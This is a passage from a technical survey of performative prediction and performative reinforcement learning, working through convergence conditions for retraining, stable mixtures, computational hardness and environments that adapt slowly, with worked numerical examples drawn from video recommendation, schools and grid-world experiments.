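The last column compares the policy's reward over an infinite horizon with that of the best reply to the environment the policy has produced. Without a penalty, the stable policy is θ = 0, which gives up no reward by this measure. A larger λ makes retraining converge faster, but to a policy that depends less on the rewards. In the last row, the site chooses between its two options almost at random.

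### When the transitions change too

When the transitions change, the feasible set changes too. The supervised proof then fails at steps 1 and 2, because they compare g with g′ in the same problem.

Mandal and colleagues get around this with the dual problem, which replaces the constraint on each state s by a price h(s). The prices can be any real numbers, so the dual problem has the same feasible set in every round. Setting aside the requirement that frequencies not be negative, the solution satisfies

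d(s, a) = [r(s, a) − h(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)] / λ.

h(s) acts as the value of being in state s. A state-action pair gets more visits the more its reward plus the value of the next state exceeds the value of the current state.

The proof first shows that the dual objective is strongly convex, with a constant of A(1 − γ)²/λ, where A is the number of actions. Next, it limits how much the dual gradient can change when rewards and transitions change. That limit depends on the size of the prices, which the authors put at no more than 3S/(1 − γ)², where S is the number of states. The supervised argument then shows that similar occupancy measures lead to similar prices, and the formula above translates this back into occupancy measures. The result is that retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalized problem if

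λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

Two of the four powers of 1 − γ come from the curvature of the dual, and the other two come from the bound on the prices. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to 0.01, λ has to be about 2 million. In the last row of the table, where only rewards change, the formula gives 4,800, but the true threshold is 0.02.

The proof also has a gap. The bound on the prices holds only for λ up to roughly SA, the number of state-action pairs, because the equation for the prices contains the starting distribution, which does not shrink as λ grows. Beyond that, prices can grow in proportion to λ, and a stronger penalty no longer weakens the effect of the transitions.

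In a small example, retraining fails to converge even with the λ that the formula gives. A viewer is either present or gone for good, and the site shows a present viewer a familiar item with probability θ and a new one otherwise. People tire of whatever they see most, so the viewer stays with probability 0.75 − 0.5θ after a familiar item and 0.25 + 0.5θ after a new one. The rewards are fixed and γ = 0.9. Here ε_p is at most 1, and the formula gives a λ of about 3.4 million. With a penalty that large, the rewards have almost no effect, and retraining picks the policy that spreads visits most evenly. Most of the discounted time falls after the viewer has left, so spreading visits evenly means showing more of whichever item keeps people longer, which is the item the site has been showing less. Starting from θ = 0.6, retraining gives 0.36, then 0.68, and ends up alternating between about 0.84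 and 0.16. The stable policy is θ = 0.5, and raising λ further does not help retraining reach it.

So the claim that some λ guarantees convergence for any given sensitivities is wrong when transitions can change. A correct theorem needs a separate limit on ε_p, and Mandal and colleagues' result on *repeated gradient ascent* includes one. In that method, the learner takes one gradient step of size η to increase the penalized objective, then moves to the nearest feasible occupancy measure. With η = 1/λ, the step size used in the theorem, the update lands on the feasible point closest to r/λ. Full retraining lands on the same point, so the theorem covers it too. For ten states, γ = 0.9 and ε_r = 0.01, the theorem requires a λ of only about 510, but it also requires ε_p to be below about 0.00000014, so the transitions must barely respond to the deployed policy.

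### What a stable point of the penalized problem is worth

A policy that is stable in the penalized problem need not be stable in the original one. Mandal and colleagues bound the difference. In its own environment, the penalized solution beats every alternative once the penalty is included, so it can fall short of the best reward by no more than the alternative's penalty. The sum of squared frequencies is at most 1/(1 − γ)², so the shortfall is at most

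λ / (2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.9, this bound is 50λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, total reward cannot exceed 10, so the bound is uninformative once λ reaches 0.2. At a λ of 2 million, it allows a shortfall of about 100 million. With ten states and four actions, the penalty then ranges from 2.5 million for perfectly even visits to 100 million for visits concentrated on one pair. Total rewards can differ by at most 10, which is negligible compared with that range, so the solution is close to the most even spread of visits that the transitions allow.

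Mandal and colleagues point out that the shortfall in their formula vanishes as the sensitivities go to zero, but in the ten-state case both sensitivities would have to be about one ten-billionth before the formula guaranteed a shortfall of at most 1. The guarantee is much stronger when only the rewards respond. With ε_r = 0.01, a λ just above 0.01 is enough, and the shortfall is then at most about 0.5 out of a possible 10. This could give a useful guarantee to a site whose recommendations change what viewers enjoy but not how they move between recorded states.

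### Learning from samples

So far the learner has known the new rewards and transitions exactly. In practice it has only the records collected under the policy it deployed, so it faces an *offline* learning problem. To make those records sufficient, Mandal and colleagues assume that the best penalized policy in the new environment visits no state-action pair more than B times as often as the deployed policy does. The penalty helps satisfy this assumption because it keeps the site trying different actions. In the one-state example, every λ above 0.02 leads to a policy that uses both actions.

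The learner then solves an estimated version of the penalized problem as a *saddle point*, maximizing over occupancy measures and minimizing over the Lagrange multipliers. With enough samples per round, it gets within a distance δ of the stable solution with high probability. The number of samples needed grows as 1/δ⁴, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data. Oddly, the formula gives a smaller sample size when the environment is more sensitive, because higher sensitivity calls for a larger λ, and a heavily penalized solution depends less on the data. The theorem requires twice the λ needed for exact retraining and relies on the same bound on the multipliers, so it needs the same correction.

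Some of the records may also be false, since fake accounts can distort a recommender's data and users can deliberately feed a chatbot bad examples. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary replace a fraction q of the data points with arbitrary values. A single extreme value can shift an ordinary average by any amount, so they solve for the saddle point using gradient estimates that limit the influence of outliers. Retraining then converges to an approximately stable policy, with an error proportional to √q.

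Pollatos and colleagues prove that when gradients are wrong by a bounded amount, no deterministic method can always find the saddle point exactly, and that the unavoidable error grows in proportion to the gradient error, as their own method's error does. They also need broader coverage than the 2023 theorem does, because the deployed policy must visit every state-action pair. A site could arrange this by showing some items at random.

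### Many states, few features

Real recommenders have too many states to list. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, describe each state-action pair by D known features and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. Deploying a policy changes the coefficients. The penalty applies to the policy's total discounted features instead of its individual visit frequencies. Two occupancy measures with the same features therefore incur the same penalty, so the objective is no longer strongly concave. The new proof tracks a combination of the dual variables and bounds each round's error by the errors of the previous two rounds.

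This theorem does limit the sensitivity of the transitions separately from λ. For ten states and four actions with γ = 0.9, it requires a transition sensitivity below about 0.00009, using the constants that Mandal and Radanović suggest for the case without shared features. With a transition sensitivity of 0.00008 and a reward sensitivity of 0.01, a λ of about 0.08 is enough, whereas the 2023 formula requires about 91,000. The shortfall is then at most about 4 out of 10, so the guarantee is weak but no longer empty.

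The number of samples depends on the number of features, D, and not on the number of states. But the theorem also assumes that the features of any two achievable occupancy measures differ in proportion to the difference between the measures. A policy has S(A − 1) free probabilities, and if every state is reachable, different choices of them give different occupancy measures. D must be at least S(A − 1) to distinguish them all, so a system with a million states and two actions needs at least a million features. Mandal and Radanović note that without the assumption, retraining may end at another occupancy measure with the same features as the stable one. The theorem improves the constants considerably, but its assumption excludes systems in which a few features summarize many states, where linear models are most useful and the saving in samples would be large.

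### The grid-world experiments

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a simulated grid in which several agents jointly steer one actor from a starting cell to a goal. The first agent, the learner, proposes a direction for each move, and the others, the followers, can override it by majority. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The penalty is 0.01 for an ordinary step, 0.02 for some cells and 0.5 for dangerous cells. A follower that intervenes receives a penalty of 0.05. Each follower uses its own faulty map, in which every cell other than the start and the goal has a 30 per cent chance of being redrawn at random, so some interventions do harm.

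The followers act as the changing environment. After each new policy, they calculate the value of each of their actions and choose one with probability proportional to exp(b × value). The number b sets how strongly they favor higher-value actions. If one action's value is 0.05 higher than another's, they prefer it by odds of about 1.3 to 1 when b = 5, and about 22,000 to 1 when b = 200.

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, full retraining converged at b = 5 but did not converge within 1,000 rounds at b = 200. At b = 10, it converged only when λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ increased. Gradient ascent converged with step sizes up to about 1/λ and diverged with larger ones. When the learner used sampled runs of up to 100 moves, more runs per round brought it closer to the stable solution. With 500 or 1,000 runs, solving for the saddle point directly worked better than first estimating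 the rewards and transitions.

These results agree with the theory about what helps and hurts convergence, but not about how large a penalty is needed. Mandal and colleagues do not report the grid's sensitivities, so the exact penalty the theory requires is unknown. With ten states and sensitivities of 0.01, the 2023 formula would require a λ about two million times larger than the one that worked. For λ = 1 to satisfy the formula with ten states, both sensitivities would have to be below about five billionths, and followers who override the learner's moves surely respond more than that.

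These experiments mainly track how far the occupancy measure moves from one round to the next, which shows whether retraining has settled but not how much reward the final policy collects. Even at λ = 1, the shortfall formula allows a loss of 50, more than the total reward available, so a policy that has stopped changing could still be a poor response to the followers it has produced.

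## What can be guaranteed when the response is strong or abrupt?

Suppose a school predicts each pupil's risk of dropping out and gives extra help whenever the prediction exceeds 1/2. The help always works, and without it the pupil always drops out. The outcome is 0 (the pupil stays) if the prediction exceeds 1/2 and 1 (the pupil drops out) otherwise. Perdomo and colleagues used this threshold response to show how retraining can fail. Under squared-error loss, the best prediction after each round is the outcome that just occurred. A prediction of 1 produces the outcome 0, so the school retrains to predict 0. That produces the outcome 1, and the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

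No stable prediction exists in this example, so a better search method would not find one. The optimal prediction is exactly 1/2, where the outcome is 1 and the squared error is 1/4. Every other prediction has a larger error.

### When a stable model exists but is hard to find

A stable model exists, however strong the response, if the data change continuously with the model, the loss is strongly convex, and the parameters are bounded. If there is only one parameter, a stable model is also easy to find. The learner deploys the model in the middle of the range, checks whether retraining would raise or lower the parameter, keeps the half of the range in that direction, and repeats. This method doesn't extend to many parameters.

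Retraining contracts when εβ/m is below 1, as the previous section explained. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that, above 1, finding even one stable model is PPAD-complete, so no method is likely to find one efficiently in general.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The standard illustration is a huge network of one-way streets in which every junction has at most one street in and one street out. Someone who starts at a junction with no street in must eventually reach a dead end, but the route may pass through more junctions than any computer could visit. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, including finding Nash equilibria in general games. Nobody knows of such a method, and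 most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof uses very simple models. Let the data consist of a single point z = g(θ), and let the loss be half the squared distance between θ and z. The best model for these data is z itself, so one round of retraining turns θ into g(θ). Both β and m are 1, which makes εβ/m equal to the sensitivity of g. Now take any hard problem of finding a fixed point of a map T, and let g move a small step s toward T(θ):

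g(θ) = (1 − s)θ + sT(θ).

The maps g and T have the same fixed points, but the sensitivity of g is close to 1 when s is small. A small s also reduces accuracy, because an error of δ in the fixed point of g corresponds to an error of δ/s in the fixed point of T.

The problem stays hard even if g is affine (a linear function plus a constant), because every parameter must stay between 0 and 1. Without that constraint, finding the stable model would only require solving a system of linear equations. For an error of δ, measured from the slope of the loss, some hard cases have εβ/m of at most 1 + δ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 when δ = 0.001. But Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast algorithm that works if εβ/m exceeds 1 by no more than a small multiple of δ⁴.

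They also prove a lower bound that requires no assumption about PPAD. If a learner can only deploy models and see what retraining returns, the number of rounds it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A particular system may be much easier, as the simulated bank was in the previous section.

### Stable mixtures

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids both obstacles by letting the learner choose at random among several models. This random choice is a *stable mixture* if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. The individual models in it need not be stable.

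To find one, they use *online learning*, in which a learner picks a model θₜ in each round t, sees a data point zₜ, and suffers the loss ℓ(zₜ; θₜ). Its *regret* after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

Regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ).

An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret, Regret/T, goes to zero as T grows. Several standard algorithms are no-regret even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. A population that responds to the deployed model can be treated as such an opponent, so the regret bound holds however people respond.

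Suppose a learner deploys a no-regret algorithm for T rounds and forms the uniform mixture of its T models. The mixture's expected loss is the average of the models' losses, each on the data produced by that model. A rival model's loss is averaged over the same data. The difference between the two averages is the learner's average regret against that rival, apart from sampling error, which has mean zero because each zₜ is a fresh draw from the data that θₜ produces. In expectation, no rival can beat the mixture by more than Regret/T. The proof doesn't require comparing the data from two different models, so it needs no bound on sensitivity.

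Ordinary retraining does not have low regret in the threshold example. Its squared error is 1 in every round, while a constant prediction of 1/2 would have had an error of 1/4 on the same outcomes. If the school retrains on all the data so far instead of only the latest round, its prediction is the average of past outcomes. The rounds then go as follows, starting from 0.5.

| Round | Prediction | Outcome | Squared error |
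|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.360 |

The predictions are exactly 1/2 in odd rounds and approach 1/2 from above in even rounds. The average regret is 0.12 after ten rounds and 0.0024 after a thousand. Farina and Perdomo give a formula that puts nearly all the later predictions at or just below 1/2, but this must be a slip. If it were correct, every outcome would then be 1, so always predicting 1 would give no error and the mixture would not be stable. They are right that the mixture is also nearly optimal here, because its average error approaches 1/4.

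For strongly convex losses, the average regret of this kind of retraining is at most G²(1 + ln T)/(2mT), where G is the largest possible gradient. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the average regret of gradient descent with shrinking steps falls in proportion to 1/√T. This second result covers the linear loss in the previous section, which made ordinary retraining alternate at any sensitivity above zero.

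Convexity itself is necessary, however. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the outcome z always equals the deployed prediction θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which is lowest for predictions far from the outcome. Every deployed prediction therefore has the maximum loss of 1. Whatever mixture of predictions the learner uses, a constant prediction of either 0 or 1 would have reduced the average loss on the same outcomes by at least 1/4.

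A stable mixture is also a weaker guarantee than a stable model. It is stable only on average over all its models, so a school that looked only at the pupils for whom it predicted 1/2 would find that they all dropped out, and would want to predict 1 for them. The mixture can also be far from optimal. Perdomo showed that even a single stable forecast can be the worst available, using the event whose probability always equals the forecast.

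The guarantee also assumes that people respond to the model drawn for them, not to the mixture as a whole. If pupils reacted to the school's average prediction, which is slightly above 1/2, all the outcomes would be 0 and a prediction of 0 would be perfectly accurate. The assumption is reasonable for a school that acts on one prediction per pupil, but less so for a video site whose viewers form habits from everything it shows them.

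### Fewer deployments, and sometimes one model

A no-regret algorithm may need about 1/δ² deployments, or 10,000 when δ = 0.01, to find a mixture that is stable to within δ. A large platform may be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. The second paper by Farina and Perdomo reduces the number of deployments to about d log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters, again without any assumption about the response.

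The method keeps a region of models that might still beat every model deployed so far. It deploys a model near the middle of that region and measures the slope of the loss on the resulting data. Because the loss is convex, any model that does better on those data must lie on the downhill side, so the method discards the other side. Once the region is small enough, no single model can beat all the deployed ones by more than δ. The minimax theorem from game theory then guarantees that some weighted mixture of the deployed models is stable to within δ, and the learner can compute the weights without deploying more models.

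In the threshold example, this is repeated halving. The school deploys 1/2, sees the outcome 1 and looks higher. It deploys 3/4, sees 0 and looks lower, then tries 5/8, and so on. After ten deployments, an equal mixture of 1/2 and the latest prediction, 1/2 + 1/1024, is stable to within 0.0005.

Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better than d log(1/δ) deployments when δ is below about 1/d. For small models, this is a large saving over the older method. But for a model with a million parameters and δ = 0.01, d log(1/δ) is in the millions, so the older method needs far fewer deployments.

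If εβ/m is at most 1, a mixture can be replaced by one model whose parameters are the average of those in the mixture. This model is stable to within δ, provided the mixture meets a slightly stronger condition on gradients, which the method for finding the mixture can guarantee. Averaging works even when εβ/m is exactly 1, where retraining may not converge, and the number of deployments needed does not grow as εβ/m approaches 1. By contrast, retraining with εβ/m at 0.999 can take about 6,900 rounds to reduce its distance from the stable model a thousandfold. Averaging fails in the threshold example because the average of 1/2 and a slightly higher prediction is above 1/2, so the outcome is always 0.

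### Why policies are harder than predictions

Mandal shows that mixtures also remove the sensitivity assumptions in performative reinforcement learning, but only for a weaker kind of stability.

Let V(π′; π) again be the return of playing π′ in the environment that π has produced. The *global gap* of a mixture is the most that any one rival policy π′ could gain on average in the environments that the mixture produces:

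global gap = max over π′ of the average of V(π′; π) − V(π; π),

where the average is over policies π drawn from the mixture. A mixture is globally stable if this gap is zero.

The gain V(π′; π) − V(π; π) equals a weighted sum of one-step gains over all states, divided by 1 − γ. The one-step gain at a state is how much the learner would gain by following π′ for one step and then returning to π, and its weight is how often π′ visits that state. The *local gap* uses the same one-step gains but weights them by how often the deployed policy π visits each state. It therefore measures whether a small change of policy looks worthwhile, not whether a complete switch would be.

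The local gap can always be driven toward zero, even if the environment responds abruptly. Mandal uses *Hedge*, a standard no-regret algorithm, separately in each state. The learner starts by choosing all actions with equal probability. After each deployment it multiplies the probability of action a in state s by

exp(η × w(s) × Q(s, a))

and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here η is a step size, w(s) is how often the deployed policy visits s, and Q(s, a) is the return from taking a in s and then following the deployed policy. After T rounds with a suitable η, the uniform mixture of the deployed policies has a local gap of at most

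√(S ln A / (2T)) / (1 − γ)²,

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For rewards between 0 and 1, ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, getting this bound down to 1, out of a possible return of 10, takes about 69,000 deployments. The version that learns from samples also needs to start trials from any state and action it chooses, which is possible in a simulator but hard with real viewers.

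### The survival chain

Mandal uses the survival chain example to show that a small local gap can coexist with a large global one. In its simplest version, a new viewer makes two visits to a video site, which shows item 1 or item 2 each time. One item keeps the viewer and the other drives the viewer away for good, and these roles are the same on both visits. A viewer who stays through both visits then yields a reward of 1 per step forever, worth 0.9²/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1 when γ = 0.9. The population reacts against the site's policy, so the item that keeps viewers is always the one that makes that policy retain fewer of them.

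If the site shows item 1 with probability y₁ on the first visit and y₂ on the second, it keeps a share y₁y₂ of viewers when item 1 is right and (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) when item 2 is right. The product of these two shares is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4, and no deployed policy can keep more than a quarter of its viewers.

The table gives the share of viewers that three policies keep in each environment.

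| Policy | Item 1 is right | Item 2 is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always item 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always item 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss on each visit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In either environment, one of the two constant policies keeps every viewer and the other keeps none. So whatever mixture the site uses, at least one constant policy would keep half the viewers or more on average. The mixture keeps at most a quarter, so its global gap is at least 8.1 × (0.5 − 0.25), or about 2.0.

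The local gap, however, can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the site alternates between showing item 1 with probability 0.49 and with probability 0.51. Item 1 is the right choice when the probability is 0.49, and item 2 is right when it is 0.51. Changing the choice on one visit helps in half of the deployments and hurts in the other half, so the local gap is about 0.08. The global gap is 2.1, because a constant policy gets both visits right in half of the deployments, while a policy that chooses at random on each visit rarely gets both right.

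This doesn't contradict the result for predictions, because that result requires a convex loss. Here the return is not concave in the policy, since the chance of keeping a viewer is a product of the choices on the two visits. Occupancy measures make the problem linear when the transitions are fixed, but here the same policy has a different occupancy measure in each environment. With only one visit, the return would be linear in the policy and the two gaps would be equal.

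### Limits on how far the transitions can move

To guarantee global stability, Mandal assumes a *bounded transition range*, meaning that the real transition probabilities always stay within τ of some fixed set of probabilities. For each state and action, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. Within that range, the transitions can change abruptly. The rewards can respond in any way, as long as they stay between 0 and 1.

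The algorithm is Hedge without the weight w(s). With a suitable step size, its global gap after T rounds is at most

√(ln A / (2T)) / (1 − γ)² + γτ/(1 − γ)³.

The first term goes to zero, and if the transitions never change, τ is zero too, so the mixture becomes globally stable no matter how strongly the rewards respond. This improves on penalized retraining, which needs a penalty larger than the sensitivity of the rewards and gives up some reward.

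The second term does not shrink with more rounds. It arises because a rival policy visits states at different rates in different environments, so good performance on average in each state no longer ensures good performance overall. With γ = 0.9 the term is 900τ. Since the total return cannot exceed 10, the guarantee is trivial once τ reaches about 0.011.

Mandal also proves a lower bound of γτ/(8(1 − γ)), or 1.125τ when γ = 0.9, which is 800 times smaller than the upper bound. The proof uses a single choice among at least 20 actions. All but one succeed with probability 1/2. The exception has a success probability slightly above 1/2 when the learner plays it less than half the time, and slightly below 1/2 otherwise. A learner with too little data cannot tell which action is the exception.

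The paper concludes that a gap proportional to τ is unavoidable, but its lower bound applies only to learners with at most A/(24τ²) recorded runs, about 8,300 for 20 actions and τ = 0.01. The example used for that bound involves only one decision, so the local and global gaps are equal, and weighted Hedge drives both to zero given enough data. The survival chain gives a lower bound that holds however much data the learner has. With two visits, this bound is γ²τ²/(4(1 − γ)), or about 2τ² when γ = 0.9. For τ = 0.001, the best global gap that a learner with unlimited data could guarantee therefore lies between about 0.000002 and 0.9.

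### Several learners at once

A response that is mild for one learner can become strong when several learners affect the same people. Suppose several firms predict the same quantity, and each firm's prediction lowers the outcome by 0.3 for every unit it rises. If one firm retrains alone, its distance from the stable prediction is multiplied by 0.3 each round, so it converges. If four firms retrain together, the factor is 1.2, so their predictions diverge. They would converge if each firm moved only halfway toward its new best prediction each round.

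In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study learners that all predict the same outcome. Under some conditions, the learners reach a point that is both stable and optimal, wherever they start. But if they update too aggressively, their predictions can become unstable and even chaotic, meaning that they follow fixed rules but are practically impossible to forecast because tiny differences in the starting point grow quickly.

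Farina and Perdomo show that if several learners each use a no-regret algorithm, the mixture of all the rounds is stable for every learner, regardless of how many there are or how strongly they affect one another. But to use this mixture, the learners must all draw the same round, so competing firms would need a shared source of randomness.

Mandal obtains the same kind of local stability result for policies by having each learner run weighted Hedge. Global stability can fail even if the environment never changes. For example, in a two-player version of the survival chain, an opponent chooses which action is safe and causes the same failure as the reacting population did in the earlier version.

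Global guarantees are possible in *Markov potential games*. In these games, when one player changes policy, a single function, the same for all players, changes by exactly the amount that player gains or loses. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, study such games when the players' joint policy changes the rewards and transitions. They define a *performatively stable equilibrium* as a joint policy from which no player can gain by deviating in the environment that the joint policy has produced. They prove that one exists if the environment's sensitivity is finite.

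Sahitaj and colleagues then let each player improve its own policy by gradient steps, without coordinating with the others. With ordinary gradient ascent, at least one of the joint policies deployed along the way is close to an equilibrium, but the last one need not be. With *natural policy gradient*, which multiplies action probabilities much as Hedge does, the policies eventually converge to an equilibrium. The natural version also performed better in a responsive environment in their simulated games about congestion and keeping a safe distance.

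## What changes when the environment adapts slowly and remembers?

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the environment in the basic model reacts to every deployment as if it were the first. People and institutions rarely behave that way. A viewer who has watched crime series for a year keeps some of that habit for months after a site changes its recommendations. A school that hired tutors because of one prediction system still employs them when the next system arrives. The data that follow a deployment therefore also depend on earlier deployments. *Stateful* models replace the environment map with a rule that takes the previous environment and the new policy and returns the next environment.

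### A habit that moves a fifth of the way

In the one-state example from the first section, a site shows unfamiliar videos (action a) with probability θ and familiar ones (action b) otherwise. Suppose the rewards now depend on a trait x, which measures how used viewers are to unfamiliar videos: a pays 1/2 − 0.2x and b pays 1/2 + 0.2x. If the site keeps θ fixed, x eventually equals θ, so the long-run rewards are the same as before. But in each round x moves only 20 per cent of the way:

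new x = 0.8x + 0.2θ.

After n rounds, a fraction 0.8ⁿ of the original distance remains. Suppose the site has long used the optimal policy, θ = 1/4, which earns 0.525 per step. It then retrains and switches to always playing b.

| Rounds after the switch | Distance remaining | x | Reward per step | Change from 0.525 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forecast) | 100% | 0.250 | 0.550 | +0.025 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.200 | 0.540 | +0.015 |
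| 5 | 33% | 0.082 | 0.516 | −0.009 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.027 | 0.505 | −0.020 |
| Long run | 0% | 0 | 0.500 | −0.025 |

Engineers who retrain after one round treat the rewards they see as permanent. They conclude that the switch raised reward by 0.015 per step, although it will eventually lower reward by 0.025. The new policy earns more than the old one for three rounds, so when its reward drops below 0.525 in the fourth, the engineers may well look for some other cause.

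Measuring the viewers' response doesn't help if the site measures too early. After one round, the reward for b has fallen by 0.01 for a change of 0.25 in θ, which suggests a slope of 0.04, while the long-run slope is 0.2. If the site also measures the reward for a in a small test and extrapolates both rewards linearly, it will calculate that always playing b is optimal. The same calculation gives θ = 0.19 after five rounds and 0.235 after ten, which is still slightly below the true optimum.

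### The stateful prediction model

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, introduced a rule of this kind for predictive models. If a population has distribution d and a bank deploys the model θ, the next distribution is Tr(d; θ). They assume that a change of one unit in either d or θ moves the next distribution by at most ε, with ε below 1. A bank that keeps the same model then always ends up with the same long-run distribution, wherever the population started. A *stable pair* is a model together with its long-run distribution, such that no other model fits that distribution better. With a β-smooth and m-strongly convex loss, retraining every round converges to the only stable pair if

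ε(1 + β/m) < 1.

Without memory, retraining converges when εβ/m < 1. Brown and colleagues show that this condition is not enough when the environment remembers. In their example, the outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome, and the loss is squared, so β = m. Each retraining multiplies the gap between successive models by 2ε, so at ε = 0.6 the models diverge even though εβ/m is only 0.6.

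The new condition is stricter because each round's response builds on the last. A one-unit change in the model can eventually move the distribution by ε + ε² + ε³ + …, which is ε/(1 − ε). Replacing ε with this long-run sensitivity in the old condition gives the new one. So in the example, waiting for the population to settle before each retraining would not help.

Using a single ε for both effects makes the theorem narrower than necessary. Since β is never smaller than m, the condition requires ε to be below 1/2, so it always fails when viewers keep 80 per cent of their old habit each round. If κ measures the dependence on the previous distribution and ε measures only the response to the new model, the same argument shows that retraining converges when κ + εβ/m < 1. When a fixed share of the gap closes each round, as in the habit example, this is the condition for an environment without memory,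 applied to the long-run response.

Slow adaptation can make retraining converge when it otherwise would not. In the one-state example with a penalty of λ = 0.01, each retraining replaced θ with 1/2 − 2θ, and the site alternated between 0 and 0.5. With the slow habit, the site deploys 1/2 − 2x, so the new x is 0.4x + 0.1, and both x and θ converge to 1/6, the stable value. The delay damps the site's over-corrections, but it does not stabilize feedback that reinforces itself. A response that multiplies deviations by 1.5 when instant still multiplies them by 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1 when slow.

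People may also differ in how quickly they find out about a new model. Brown and colleagues extended the loan simulation by Perdomo and colleagues to three equal groups of applicants, who reacted respectively to the bank's current model, the previous one and the one before that. At low and moderate sensitivity, a bank that retrained every third round needed fewer retrainings but more rounds to settle than one that retrained every round. At moderate sensitivity, over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37 per cent more favorable predictions than the slowest when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09 per cent more when it retrained every third round. The difference between groups disappeared once the model had settled.

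### Gradually shifting environments

Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, brought memory into performative reinforcement learning by letting the next environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. In the notation used here, changing the policy's occupancy measure by one unit changes the next rewards and transitions by at most ε, and changing the previous environment by one unit changes them by at most κ. Both constants must be below 1. Under a fixed policy, the environment then approaches a single limit, and a policy is stable if it is the best response to its own limit. Chen and Huang point out that Rank and colleagues still look for stable policies, not optimal ones.

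Rank and colleagues compare three ways of retraining, all with the quadratic penalty λ.

- *Repeated retraining* computes a new policy every round from the latest environment.
- *Delayed repeated retraining* deploys each policy for k rounds and uses only the data from the last of them.
- *Mixed Delayed Repeated Retraining* also waits k rounds but uses data from all of them, taking v times as many records from each round as from the one before.

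Waiting greatly reduces the number of retrainings if the learner knows the environment exactly. One example has ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9, κ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, and no single round changes the environment by more than 1. By the theorems, the immediate method needs at most 78 retrainings to get within 0.01 of the stable occupancy measure, and the delayed method needs at most 8. But the delayed method waits 31 rounds each time, so it takes up to 248 rounds in total.

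When the learner has only samples, the bounds are about 160 retrainings for the immediate method and 150 for the delayed one, so the delayed method has almost no advantage in retrainings. It also now needs almost 6,000 rounds. But it needs fewer samples per round. For the same λ, the immediate method needs 1/(1 − κ)⁴ times as many, or 625 times when κ = 0.8. The λ that the delayed method requires also shrinks in proportion to ε, so a weak penalty is enough when the environment barely responds to the policy.

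The mixed method relies on old records being useful when the environment changes slowly. Each round further back, the data can be up to 1/κ times as far from the limit, so the theorem requires the number of records to fall by a factor v > 1/κ per round. With κ = 0.8 and v = 1.3, the last round supplies only about 23 per cent of the records, whereas the delayed method would need all of them from that round. The mixture is then on average up to six times as far from the limit as the last round's data, but eight more rounds of waiting would remove that difference.

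These guarantees have the same gap as the 2023 theorem, because Rank and colleagues reuse its bound on the dual variables, and that bound fails when λ is large. Their λ is large. For the ten-state case, the theorem for immediate retraining with exact knowledge uses about 1.4 billion. The earlier example, in which the viewer tires of whatever the site shows most, contradicts the theorem for delayed retraining. If the viewer's probabilities of staying move a fifth of the way to their new values each round and λ is very large, retraining every round converges to the stable policy, θ = 0.5, and roughly halves the remaining distance each time. A site that waits eight rounds or more between retrainings never settles, because viewers finish reacting to one over-correction before the site makes the opposite one.

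### What the grid-world comparison found

Rank and colleagues tested the three methods in a version of the 2023 grid world with one follower. In each round, the follower replaced a share w of its old policy with a response to the learner's new one, so κ = 1 − w. They set γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, and each round they gave the learner 1,000 runs of up to 50 moves. They ran each experiment for about 12,000 rounds and repeated it 20 times. The delayed and mixed methods usually retrained every third round.

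The mixed method settled fastest at all four values of w, from 0.15 to 0.95. Its success at 0.95 is surprising, because an environment with so little memory should favor immediate retraining. Rank and colleagues attribute it to the larger amount of data. With v = 1.1, the mixed method uses about 2,700 runs per retraining, while the other two use 1,000 and discard the rest. The advantage is real, since all three methods collect the same data. But the other two were not tested with old records pooled, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from waiting.

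The values of v tested were 1.1, 1.5 and 1.8, which are too low to test the theorem because it requires v above 2 at w = 0.5. As in the 2023 experiments, the researchers mainly tracked whether retraining settled, but they also checked that the three methods ended with similar returns.

### Change that comes from outside

Viewers' habits also change for reasons unrelated to the site. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data in round t as a mixture,

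(1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ,

where D(θ) is the response to the deployed model, Pₜ is a distribution that the model does not affect, and αₜ is the outside share. The response to the model is again immediate, so this framework adds drift but no memory.

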